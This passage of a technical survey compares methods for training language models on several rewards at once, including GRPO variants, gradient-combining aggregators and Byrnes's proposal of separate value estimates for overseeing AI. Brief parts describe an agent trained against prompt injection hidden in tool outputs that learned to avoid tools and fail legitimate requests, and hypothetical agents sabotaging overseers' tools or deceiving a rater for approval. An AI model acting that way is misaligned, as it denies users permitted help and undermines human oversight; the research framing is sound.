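| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Over the limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On AIME, training made the answers much shorter but did not make any of the models more accurate. The smallest model's accuracy fell 6.7 points under GRPO and 0.4 under GDPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 6.3-point gap between the methods is about two problems.

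Across the three models and five sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, but it kept more answers within the limit in all fifteen.

Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models learned the easier objective first. The smallest model met the length limit on nearly every training question within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Its accuracy then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. Under GRPO, accuracy began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew longer.

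An experiment on programming problems added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer over-long responses on all four benchmarks. On the Taco benchmark, 28.0 per cent of programs had errors under GDPO, compared with 30.0 per cent under GRPO.

### Why lowering a weight did little

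A developer who cares more about accuracy than brevity might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. At length weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, at most 2.5 per cent of AIME answers exceeded the length limit with either GRPO or GDPO. At 0.25, the share rose only to 4.9 per cent with GRPO and 3.9 per cent with GDPO.

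GRPO's division explains part of this. If the model gets a question wrong every time, the rewards for its responses differ only because of length. The division then cancels the weight on length, just as it cancels a multiplier, so lowering the weight has no effect on those questions.

GDPO avoids this cancellation if developers apply the weights after normalising, as Liu and colleagues do. (Weights applied before normalising would cancel in every group.) But the weight made little difference under GDPO too. According to Liu and colleagues, a model often maximises the easier reward whatever its weight. Once all the responses to a question are short, the length reward no longer varies, so its weight has no effect.

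Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 raised accuracy on AIME slightly, from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 54.7 per cent under GDPO.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to responses that were both short and correct. This is a conditioned reward, which a response can earn only if it meets a condition on another reward.

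For the four kinds of response described earlier, the totals change from 2, 1, 1 and 0 to 2, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the long correct answer an advantage of 0.26 and the short wrong answer −0.78, where previously both received the same advantage. If every answer to a question is wrong, every total is 0, so the model no longer learns to give up sooner on problems it cannot solve.

The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit on AIME with each version of the length reward. Before training, the model exceeded it in 85.6 per cent of its answers.

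| Weight on length | Original reward, GRPO | Original reward, GDPO | Conditioned reward, GRPO | Conditioned reward, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

With the conditioned reward, each reduction in the weight made the model more likely to write long answers, but under GDPO almost all the change came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

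At a weight of 1, accuracy on AIME also rose, from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO. The higher GDPO score is above the model's 55.4 per cent before training. Both gains, of 3.1 and 4.6 points, are larger than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the original reward.

GRPO can match GDPO's accuracy if developers accept longer answers. With the conditioned reward and a length weight of 0.5, GRPO averaged 70.4 per cent across the five sets of problems, the same as GDPO with a weight of 1. But 17.1 per cent of GRPO's answers were over the length limit, compared with 4.9 per cent of GDPO's.

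### When one reward has little left to teach

GDPO gives a similar influence to every reward that varies within a group, even if the variation is tiny. *SAW* argues that this magnifies noise in rewards the model has already learned.

Suppose four responses score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on format, and 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on correctness. The first response is by far the best overall, and GRPO ranks it first. But under GDPO, its slightly low format score becomes −1.22, which cancels most of its 1.50 for correctness. The first response ends up with an advantage of 0.28, while the mostly wrong second response gets 0.72.

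The weights that *SAW* recalculates for every batch correct for this. If c is a reward's standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean, the method multiplies the normalised reward by

number of rewards × c / (sum of c over all rewards).

If the four responses above were the whole batch, c would be about 0.04 for format and 0.86 for correctness. The weights would then be about 0.1 and 1.9, which would rank the first response highest again. The calculation needs only batch averages, and it lengthened training steps by less than 3 per cent, compared with 159 to 189 per cent for a method that compared the gradients of the separate rewards.

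The reweighting improved GDPO's results only slightly. On a newer version of the tool-calling test, it raised accuracy from 33.82 to 34.02 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 35.58 to 36.62 per cent for one with 3 billion. With the larger model, GDPO alone did worse than GRPO, the method it was meant to improve, which scored 36.27 per cent. On a summarisation task where a language model judged quality and conciseness, the reweighting raised GDPO's score with the smaller model from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20.

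c also depends on where the reward's scale starts. Adding a positive constant to a reward raises its mean without changing its standard deviation, so it lowers the weight. Rewards that can be negative need such a constant because the formula requires a positive mean.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, make a related objection. A reward that is close to its maximum can keep a large influence under GDPO, even though the model has little left to gain from it. They measure how close it is directly. A reward's saturation s is the distance of its batch average from its minimum, as a fraction of its full range. Its new weight is

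w × (1 − s)^γ,

where γ sets the strength of the adjustment. When γ is 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

Suppose format averages 0.95 out of 1 and correctness averages 0.30, with equal starting weights. The new method then gives correctness 1.9 times the weight of format for γ = 0.25, 7.2 times for γ = 0.75, and 14 times for γ = 1. If a response has normalised scores of +2 for format and −1 for correctness, GDPO makes it more likely, but the new method makes it less likely when γ is above about 0.26.

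The two adjustments can give the same reward different weights. If every summary in a batch scores close to 5 out of 10, *SAW* gives that reward little weight because the scores hardly vary. The saturation rule with γ = 1 still gives it about half its original weight, because about half the range remains. Keeping that weight helps if the model can still improve, but Wang and colleagues caution that the remaining range may not be achievable. For example, a faulty checker that rejects some correct answers keeps the average score below the maximum however good the model becomes.

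Wang and colleagues compared their method with GDPO on mathematics, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their method was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also produced a larger share of over-long answers in 10 of them, although that share never exceeded 1.7 per cent. They trained each configuration only once.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a stricter length reward, which fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. The results below for trained models are averages of two or three runs, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer during testing. The overall figure covers AIME and three other sets of problems.

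| Method | Average accuracy (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 50.0 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 8.3 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 22.2 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 25.6 | 855 |
| Saturation rule, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 | 28.3 | 856 |

The saturation rule was the only method with a higher average accuracy than the original model. Its 2.5-point lead over SAW is similar to the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.1 points for the saturation rule and 1.7 for SAW. Every method did much worse than the original model on AIME. The saturation rule preserved average accuracy by improving on easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest ones fell by more than 20 percentage points.

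Results on code were mixed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the saturation rule passed more tests than one trained with GDPO on three of four benchmarks and fewer on the other. It also produced a larger share of programs with errors on three of the four benchmarks and an equal share on one.

### When rewards overlap

Some rewards carry much the same information, such as whether a program runs and whether it passes its tests. CorrGRPO adjusts for this overlap. The paper mainly criticises GRPO's standard deviation, which depends on both how much each reward varies and how closely the rewards move together. A reward with a large scale can dominate this calculation.

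CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward but changes the number it divides by. For two rewards that both vary within the group, the formula is

advantage = (R − group mean) / √(2 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the rewards, from −1 when they move in exactly opposite ways to +1 when they move together. If a developer accidentally counts the same reward twice, every difference in the total doubles. But ρ is 1, so the divisor is 2 and the duplicate has no effect.

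CorrGRPO uses the same divisor for every response in a group, so it cannot separate responses with equal totals. It only changes how much the group counts relative to other groups. It also doesn't fix the collapse in groups of two. If the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. If the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards vary together, so the divisor is 2 and the advantages are the same as before.

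Even so, CorrGRPO did better than GDPO on code. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 programming problems, using the seven rewards listed earlier. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
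| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO performed almost equally well except at the largest model size. GDPO distinguishes more combinations of rewards than either of the other methods, so this result counts against the idea that making more distinctions is enough to improve training. Using CorrGRPO's divisor in GDPO's final rescaling lowered the largest model's average from 48.88 to 48.21 per cent.

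CorrGRPO also improved tool calling by 1.8 to 2.7 points over GRPO in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the correlations stay the same, CorrGRPO differs only by a constant factor from GRPO without the division. That variant's failure to learn the format in the earlier experiment therefore probably depended on the particular rewards and model.

In the last task, an agent had to complete a user's request while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. It earned a usefulness reward for completing the request and a security reward for resisting the attack. These rewards can conflict, because an agent that avoids its tools altogether can earn the security reward but fails many legitimate requests.

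GRPO had this side effect on one model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the model completed 64.75 per cent of attack-free requests on Agent Security Bench, a test that Hu and colleagues did not use for training. It completed 30.00 per cent after training with GRPO and 59.75 per cent after training with CorrGRPO. Its combined score for usefulness and security was 42.00 per cent before training, 31.38 per cent with GRPO and 47.88 per cent with CorrGRPO. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the combined score was only 1.25 points higher with CorrGRPO than with GRPO.

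## Can the gradients be combined instead of the rewards?

GRPO and its variants combine the rewards for each response into one advantage before they compute a gradient, so the gradient doesn't show which rewards the update will raise or lower. Other methods first compute the full Jacobian, which contains a separate gradient for each objective, and then choose the update. They usually look for an update that improves every objective, or at least worsens none.

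In the earlier example of conflicting gradients, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1), following their average lowered the first reward, but a small step along a different weighted sum would have raised both rewards. Several methods find suitable weights at every step, without trial and error.

### Pareto stationarity

Training may reach a Pareto stationary policy, where no direction improves every objective to first order. Chen and colleagues use an equivalent definition, that some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 0) average to zero with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. When the gradients average to zero, the first-order changes in the objectives from any step also average to zero under the same weights, so they cannot all be positive.

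If the objectives are smooth and the parameters can take any value, every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto stationary. If a policy were not Pareto stationary, a small enough step in some direction would improve every objective, so the policy would not be Pareto optimal.

A Pareto-stationary point is not always Pareto optimal. As with a single objective, training can settle at a local optimum that is far worse than the best solution. Xu and colleagues note that finding a Pareto-optimal solution is NP-hard in general when the objectives are not convex, so researchers usually aim for Pareto stationarity instead.

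A Pareto stationary point may also fail to be Pareto optimal when every loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Quinton and Rey use the two losses x² and y², which are both lowest at (0, 0). At (0, 5) the losses are 0 and 25, and the gradient of the first loss is zero. Putting all the weight on the first loss makes the weighted average of the gradients zero, so the point is Pareto stationary, even though moving to (0, 0) would reduce the second loss to 0 without raising the first. Chen and colleagues note that for convex losses, a Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal if every weight in the zero average is positive.

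### MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) tries to help whichever objective would gain least from the update. For rewards, it chooses the step d that maximises

(min over i of gᵢ · d) − ½‖d‖².

The second term penalises long steps. Without it, any direction that raised every reward would look better the further the step went. Nguyen, Le and Tran (2024), in *Adaptive multi-gradient methods for quasiconvex vector optimization and applications to multi-task learning*, show that the solution is a weighted sum of the gradients. The argument has three steps:

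1. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average. MGDA therefore maximises the lowest value of (Σλᵢgᵢ) · d − ½‖d‖² over all weights λ that are zero or more and sum to one.
2. For fixed weights, the best d is Σλᵢgᵢ itself, which gives a value of ½‖Σλᵢgᵢ‖².
3. The problem is convex, so we can choose the weights first. The weights that give the lowest value are those that make Σλᵢgᵢ as short as possible.

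MGDA's update is therefore the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, a weight of λ on g₁ gives the average (3λ − 2, 1 − λ), which is shortest at λ = 0.7. The update is then (0.1, 0.3), which raises both rewards by 0.1. If the shortest average is zero, the policy is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops.

MGDA gives long gradients little weight. If g₂ doubles in length to (−4, 2), its weight falls from 0.3 to about 0.17. If a gradient shrinks towards zero, so does the whole update, even when other objectives could still improve. For example, with the losses x² and y², MGDA lowers both at the same rate until one gradient reaches zero. If the losses start at 1 and 25, small steps bring them to 0 and 24, where training stalls.

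### PCGrad, CAGrad and UPGrad

Projecting Conflicting Gradients (PCGrad) edits each gradient before combining them. If gᵢ conflicts with gⱼ, PCGrad removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.

Here, g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), and g₂ becomes (0, 1). Each edited gradient is at right angles to the original gradient it conflicted with. PCGrad adds the edited gradients. Their average, (0.1, 0.7), raises the first reward by 0.1 and the second by 0.5.

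Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad) is a compromise between MGDA and the average gradient. It maximises the smallest improvement in any objective, but the update's distance from the average gradient can be at most c times that gradient's length. When c is 0, the update is the average gradient, and as c grows, the method approaches MGDA.

For c = 0.5, CAGrad's update in the example has to stay within about 0.35 of the average gradient, (−0.5, 0.5). The first reward gains less than the second throughout that range, so CAGrad raises the first entry as far as it can, which gives (−0.15, 0.5). This update still lowers the first reward, though by much less than the average does. Neither reward falls if c is at least 0.71. Quinton and Rey prove that for any c below 1, some gradients exist for which CAGrad's update makes an objective worse.

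Quinton and Rey's UPGrad replaces each gradient with the closest update that lowers no reward to first order, then averages the results. For g₁ and g₂, these updates are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), the same edited gradients as in PCGrad, so UPGrad also gives (0.1, 0.7). Averaging the gradients first and then finding the closest allowed update would instead give (0, 0.5), which leaves the first reward unchanged to first order.

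| Method | Update | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.15, 0.5) | −0.15 | +0.79 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| PCGrad (averaged), UPGrad | (0.1, 0.7) | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Averaged PCGrad and UPGrad always give the same result for two objectives, but they can differ for three or more. PCGrad removes conflicts one at a time, in random order, and removing one can bring back another. In Quinton and Rey's example, the gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). If PCGrad first compares (1, 0) with the third gradient, it changes (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4). This conflicts with the second gradient, so PCGrad changes it to (0.8, 0), which conflicts with the third again.

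Depending on the order, PCGrad's total update in this example is (0.4, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2), (0.4, −0.2) or (0.8, −0.2), and each of these lowers at least one reward. The point is Pareto stationary, because half the first gradient plus the other two gives zero. UPGrad's update there is zero, but PCGrad still moves, and its random order determines which reward falls.

### Jacobian descent

Ordinary gradient descent works on a loss that ranks every pair of parameter settings. Quinton and Rey's Jacobian descent works on a list of losses, ordered only by Pareto dominance. Its update is

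θ ← θ − ηA(J),

where J is the Jacobian and A is the aggregator. MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and UPGrad are all special cases with different aggregators. If the aggregator never conflicts with a gradient, each step leaves every loss the same or lower to first order. Training moves down the partial order and never has to decide between two results that Pareto dominance leaves unranked.

Quinton and Rey propose three properties for an aggregator:

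- It is non-conflicting, so its update has a dot product of zero or more with every gradient.
- It is linear under scaling, so multiplying a gradient by a positive number multiplies that gradient's contribution to the update by the same number.
- It is weighted, so its update is a weighted sum of the gradients.

Of the eleven aggregators compared, only UPGrad has all three properties. The average gradient lacks the first, MGDA lacks the second, and CAGrad lacks the first two. PCGrad has all three when there are two objectives but lacks the first when there are more.

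They prove that with UPGrad, the losses converge to a point on the Pareto front, under these conditions:

- Every loss is convex.
- The losses are smooth, meaning that the Jacobian changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move.
- The Pareto front is closed and bounded, and for every parameter setting some Pareto-optimal setting is at least as good on every loss.
- The step size is 1/(β√m), where m is the number of losses.
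- The weights that UPGrad puts on the gradients stay bounded throughout training.

"Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization" presents its proof that UPGrad converges to a Pareto-optimal point as the first known for a non-conflicting aggregator. But gradient descent on the average of smooth convex losses also reaches such a point if the average has a minimum, because every loss has a positive weight. UPGrad's advantage is that no loss rises along the way.

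Neural network losses are not convex, and without convexity the proof shows only that the updates shrink towards zero. The proof also assumes exact gradients, but developers estimate gradients from small batches of data.

### Experiments and memory cost

Quinton and Rey tested Jacobian descent on image classification, treating the loss on each training image as a separate objective. They trained small networks on 1,024 images from each of six datasets, in batches of 32, so each Jacobian had 32 rows. They tried 72 learning rates for each aggregator and repeated everything eight times with different images, for a total of 43,776 training runs. Averaging the gradients in this setup is the same as ordinary training. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images.

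| Dataset | Average gradient | UPGrad | MGDA | PCGrad | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 69.6 | 69.7 | 41.7 | 49.1 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 47.7 | 48.1 | 32.9 | 48.1 | 42.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 68.5 | 73.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 | 68.1 |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 96.0 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 90.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.7 | 80.8 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 78.1 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 76.9 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 65.3 |

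UPGrad clearly beat ordinary training only on EuroSAT. On the other datasets the two were within half a point of each other. The older methods usually did much worse than the average gradient, though several were designed for a few tasks rather than 32 conflicting images.

UPGrad also lowered the average training loss faster than ordinary training on all six datasets, which is surprising because ordinary training minimises that average directly. Quinton and Rey suggest that UPGrad stops easy images from outweighing hard ones early in training, or that its safer updates allow a higher learning rate. The gap was smaller with Adam, a more widely used optimiser. Quinton and Rey describe the conflict in this test as moderate and call for benchmarks on a wider range of real tasks, so the results provide little evidence about objectives such as helpfulness and safety.

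Storing the Jacobian takes m times as much memory as storing one gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters and three rewards, that is 21 billion numbers. In the image experiments, a direct implementation used 10 to 20 times as much memory as ordinary training.

Most of this storage is avoidable, because UPGrad's weights depend only on the gradients' dot products with themselves and each other. For g₁ and g₂, these are 1, −2 and 5, and three rewards need only six. Quinton and Rey accumulate the dot products layer by layer, discard each layer's part of the Jacobian, and then run one backward pass on the weighted sum. This method used 1.2 to 1.7 times as much memory as ordinary training and took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

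Chen and colleagues describe other shortcuts, such as using gradients with respect to the output of the last shared layer, or sampling a few objectives at each step. Shortcuts can reduce performance. Nash-MTL, another method, performed noticeably worse in its developers' tests when it reused old weights for several steps, but Xu and colleagues report that their method can reuse weights this way and still match or beat existing methods.

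### Other partial orders

Pareto dominance is a cautious order: no gain in brevity, however large, can make up for the slightest loss of correctness, or the reverse. Developers often know more than that. Suppose they are sure that a point of correctness is worth between half a point and two points of brevity. They can then rank one policy above another whenever it wins at both ends of this range, that is, on both

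2 × correctness + brevity and correctness + 2 × brevity,

with a tie allowed on one of them. A policy with returns (3, 6) now ranks above B = (4, 4), because it ties on the first sum, 12 to 12, and wins the second by 15 to 12. Pareto dominance leaves that pair unranked. A, B and C remain unranked against each other.

The changes in reward that count as improvements form a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. For Pareto dominance, the cone consists of all changes that lower no reward. *Descent Methods for Vector Optimization Problems* (Chen, Tang and Yang, 2024) studies gradient methods for orders based on other convex cones. A descent direction is one whose first-order effect lies inside the cone of improvements, and a point is stationary if it has no descent direction.

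If the cone has finitely many flat sides, developers can replace the original objectives with one weighted sum for each side and use the same methods as before. In the example, the new gradients are 2g₁ + g₂ = (0, 1) and g₁ + 2g₂ = (−3, 2). Their dot product is 2, so they don't conflict, and UPGrad averages them to get (−1.5, 1.5). This lowers the first reward by 1.5 and raises the second by 4.5, which the developers accept at every exchange rate in their range.

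A wider cone leaves fewer pairs unranked and allows more updates. Chen, Tang and Yang prove that widening the cone also never worsens the condition number, which governs how fast these methods converge. The standard MGDA-style method is highly sensitive to how developers scale the weighted sums that describe the cone, even though the scaling does not change the order. Their method adjusts the length of each gradient during training, and its performance depends much less on the scaling.

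### Does this beat a tuned weighted sum?

By 2022, papers on new gradient-combining methods routinely reported better results than a weighted sum. Two papers that year attributed this to weak baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested an equally weighted sum of the losses with standard regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The tests covered image tasks, including one with 40 facial attributes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. The plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods. The paper suggested that many of those methods help partly by acting as regularisers, and that developers can regularise a model in other ways with less computation.

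*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared the specialised methods with weighted sums on language and vision tasks, and found that they gave no improvement beyond what traditional training could achieve. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi, 2023) studied weighted sums across many combinations of tasks and model sizes. It proposed searching for good weights with a population of models trained in parallel, instead of combining gradients.

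Quinton and Rey largely accept these findings for ordinary multi-task learning. They write that the conflict between tasks is often too limited to justify computing every gradient, and that a weighted sum is then the practical choice. They still expect non-conflicting methods to help where the objectives inherently conflict.

One theoretical reason to expect this is that a weighted sum cannot reach points in a dent in the front, while a method that varies its weights may be able to. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simple functions whose front is not convex. In ten runs with random fixed weights, a weighted sum reached only two points, each of which did badly on one function. MGDA found points with more balanced trade-offs. But Xu and colleagues chose a problem with a known dent, so the result doesn't show that the fronts for large models have dents that matter in practice.

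Recent comparisons on real tasks do not clearly favour combining gradients. *DeepMTL2R* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 21 methods and compares six of them on web-search data. Each model ranked pages by two measures of relevance at once, such as clicks and time spent on the page. The tests covered all ten pairs of five measures, with ten preference settings for each pair. Weighted Tchebycheff scalarisation and a variant of MGDA did best overall. Tchebycheff scalarisation combines losses, not gradients, so this result doesn't show that separate gradients are necessary. In the molecular tests described earlier, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation also matched a method that uses separate gradients, with much less computation.

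There is less evidence from language models. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied multiple-gradient descent to Mistral-7B, rescaling the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness before combining them. They reported better results on both objectives than earlier alignment methods. Fully answering the 2022 criticism would also require a comparison with weighted sums tuned with the same amount of computation.

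Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because its gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose a model has one parameter and both rewards have a true gradient of 1, so MGDA's update should be 1. If the first gradient is estimated exactly and the second is estimated as 3 or −1 with equal probability, both estimates are right on average. But MGDA's update is then 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Averaging the two gradients avoids this bias, since it gives updates of 2 or 0, which average 1. A non-conflicting method guarantees only that its update agrees with the estimated gradients, so a reward may still fall if the estimates are wrong. Chen and colleagues list many papers on how MGDA converges with noisy gradients.

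### The starting point can settle the compromise

A method that never makes any objective worse has to stop once every further improvement on one objective would worsen another. The point where it stops depends on where training began.

For example, the losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² of a single parameter θ are lowest at θ = 1 and θ = −1 respectively. Between those values the gradients have opposite signs, and every point is both Pareto stationary and Pareto optimal. If training starts at θ = 3, both losses fall until θ reaches 1. With small steps, MGDA and UPGrad stop there or very close to it, with losses of about 0 and 4. From θ = −3, they stop near −1, with losses of about 4 and 0. From θ = 0.2, they leave θ unchanged. Gradient descent on the sum of the losses goes to θ = 0 from any of these starting points, and both losses end at 1.

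None of these results dominates another, so the guarantee of Pareto optimality doesn't help a developer choose between them. Xu and colleagues started their ten MGDA runs from random points. Nobody had specified a preference, so the variety of trade-offs they found came from those starting points.

The same could happen in fine-tuning. If an assistant starts near A = (10, 0) and every way of shortening its answers makes some of them wrong, a non-conflicting method will leave it wordy. An assistant that starts near C = (0, 10) may keep giving brief, wrong answers. A developer who wants B, or any other point in between, has to let training lower the score on one objective.

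The aggregator also affects the outcome. In the running example, a single MGDA step raises both rewards by 0.1, while UPGrad raises the second reward five times as much as the first. Over thousands of steps, the two methods can follow different paths and stop at different compromises. Changing the units of a reward can also change the path, because it changes the length of that reward's gradient.

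Developers can influence the path by giving UPGrad unequal weights when it averages the edited gradients. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the running example, the update is (0.18, 0.46), which raises the first reward by 0.18 and the second by 0.10. These weights determine how gains are divided among the rewards when no reward has to fall, but they have no effect at a Pareto-stationary point where the objectives conflict, because every non-conflicting update there leaves the conflicting rewards unchanged to first order.

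Chen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind cannot control where on the front a solution lies. They also describe methods that can, such as Exact Pareto Optimal search. This method takes a set of weights and looks for a Pareto-optimal point where the weighted losses are equal. In the one-parameter example, equal weights give θ = 0. The developer has to choose the weights, as with a weighted sum of rewards.

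## Can an agent keep its objectives separate and leave the trade-off until later?

Exact Pareto Optimal search still needs its weights before training begins. Developers may not know them by then, because users want different trade-offs and sometimes change their minds. They can instead build an agent that accepts the weights later. The agent can learn a separate value estimate for each objective and combine the estimates whenever it acts. Developers can also train a range of policies, or one policy that takes the weights as input. Or they can train one language model per reward and merge the models afterwards.

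### One value estimate per objective

In value learning, Q(s, a) estimates the return that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s. An agent with several objectives can keep one estimate for each and update them all after every action:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + η[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here rᵢ is the reward just earned on objective i, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and η is the step size. Suppose the old estimates are (2, 5), the rewards are (1, 0) and the estimates for the next action are (4, 3). If γ is 1, the rewards plus the next action's estimates come to (5, 3), and a step size of 0.5 moves the old estimates halfway there, to (3.5, 4).

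The objectives are combined only in the choice of a*, the agent's next action. The agent can take only one next action, so it needs a rule for choosing it before it can learn the value of the current action. Shah and Jeewa tested two rules, which choose the action with the highest weighted sum of the estimates or the one with the smallest Tchebycheff score. Using a separate best action for each objective would not work. If the next choice is between A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10), the correctness estimate would be based on A and the brevity estimate on C, giving a combined prediction of (10, 10), which no policy can achieve.

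Keeping separate estimates for each objective doesn't change what the agent does as long as the weights stay fixed, because multiplying each update by its weight and adding the results gives the ordinary update for one weighted reward. If developers change the weights after training, the agent can use the new weights immediately, but its estimates still describe the policy learned with the old weights.

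Suppose the assistant first picks one of two tools, and each result is scored for correctness and then brevity. The first tool always leads to (3, 1), while the second lets the assistant choose between (4, 0) and (0, 10). With all the weight on correctness, it learns that the second tool is worth (4, 0). If the developers then move all the weight to brevity, the assistant compares the learned brevity scores, 1 and 0, and picks the first tool, although the second could now give it a brevity score of 10.

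Pareto Q-learning avoids this by storing a set of vectors for each action and deleting only the dominated ones. It would record both (4, 0) and (0, 10) for the second tool, so it needs no weights to learn the values. In Shah and Jeewa's tests on the submarine task described earlier, it found nine of the ten Pareto-optimal solutions. With eleven weightings, weighted sums found two and the Tchebycheff rule found three. But Pareto Q-learning needs a table entry for every action in every situation, and it could not handle their larger task.

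The usual measure of such a set is hypervolume, the area (or volume, for three or more objectives) that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed poor result. A set can score highly on this measure and still have large gaps between its solutions. The two solutions from weighted sums lay at opposite ends of the front, yet they had 97 per cent of the full front's hypervolume.

### Byrnes's proposal

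In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) suggested using separate value estimates to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. From a single value, overseers can tell that an agent rates a plan highly, but not why. A plan to sabotage their tools might have the same value as a harmless plan to think more efficiently. A single value function also adapts slowly when developers change the reward, because the standard update carries the change back roughly one step per episode. Byrnes compares this to a car whose wheels respond late to the steering wheel.

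In his design, the agent receives each component of the reward separately, learns a value for each, and adds the values when it compares options. Developers could then see which component makes a plan attractive. They could also drop a component from the sum, starting with the agent's next comparison. Replacing the sum with the minimum would make the agent act only if every component favours the action.

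In Byrnes's design, a single total reward still trains the policy, which determines the options the agent considers. After a change of reward, the agent would keep considering options that used to be rewarded, but the new values would count against them. He expects 20 value outputs to add only a few per cent to a neural network's computation, because they share nearly all of the network, whereas separate policies would multiply the computation several times.

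Readers raised three main objections in the comments:

- The idea was not new. One commenter pointed to successor features, a 2017 method that predicts what a policy will encounter, so that developers can apply a new reward to the old predictions.
- The delay affects only some agents. An agent that plans with a model of the world can work out that an outcome no longer pays and change course immediately. Byrnes replied that "model-based" covers too many kinds of agent for this to hold in general.
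- Comparing options doesn't strictly require a scalar, because another ordered set of values could do the same job. Byrnes answered that he could think of no practical scheme that differed fundamentally from scalars.

By August 2021 Byrnes was more confident in the idea because he had come to believe that the brain does much the same thing. But the post includes no experiment. The tool example also suggests that control would be less immediate than he hoped, because the old estimates still describe the old policy.

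The readings would also show which reward an agent expects, but not how it plans to get it. If human approval is one component, helping the rater and deceiving the rater could both score highly on it. Byrnes claims only that the readings would partly help with interpretability. Most language models also do not use value estimates when generating text. PPO uses them only during training and GRPO does not use them at all, so editing them after training would not affect the model's output.

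### Many policies, or one that reads the weights

A more direct approach is to train a policy for each of many weightings of the objectives and choose among them at run time. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent from 2023 that works this way. It watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate.

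The number of policies grows quickly. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. For large models, researchers therefore prefer one model that can serve any weights. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Give the model the weights along with a question, and sample some responses.
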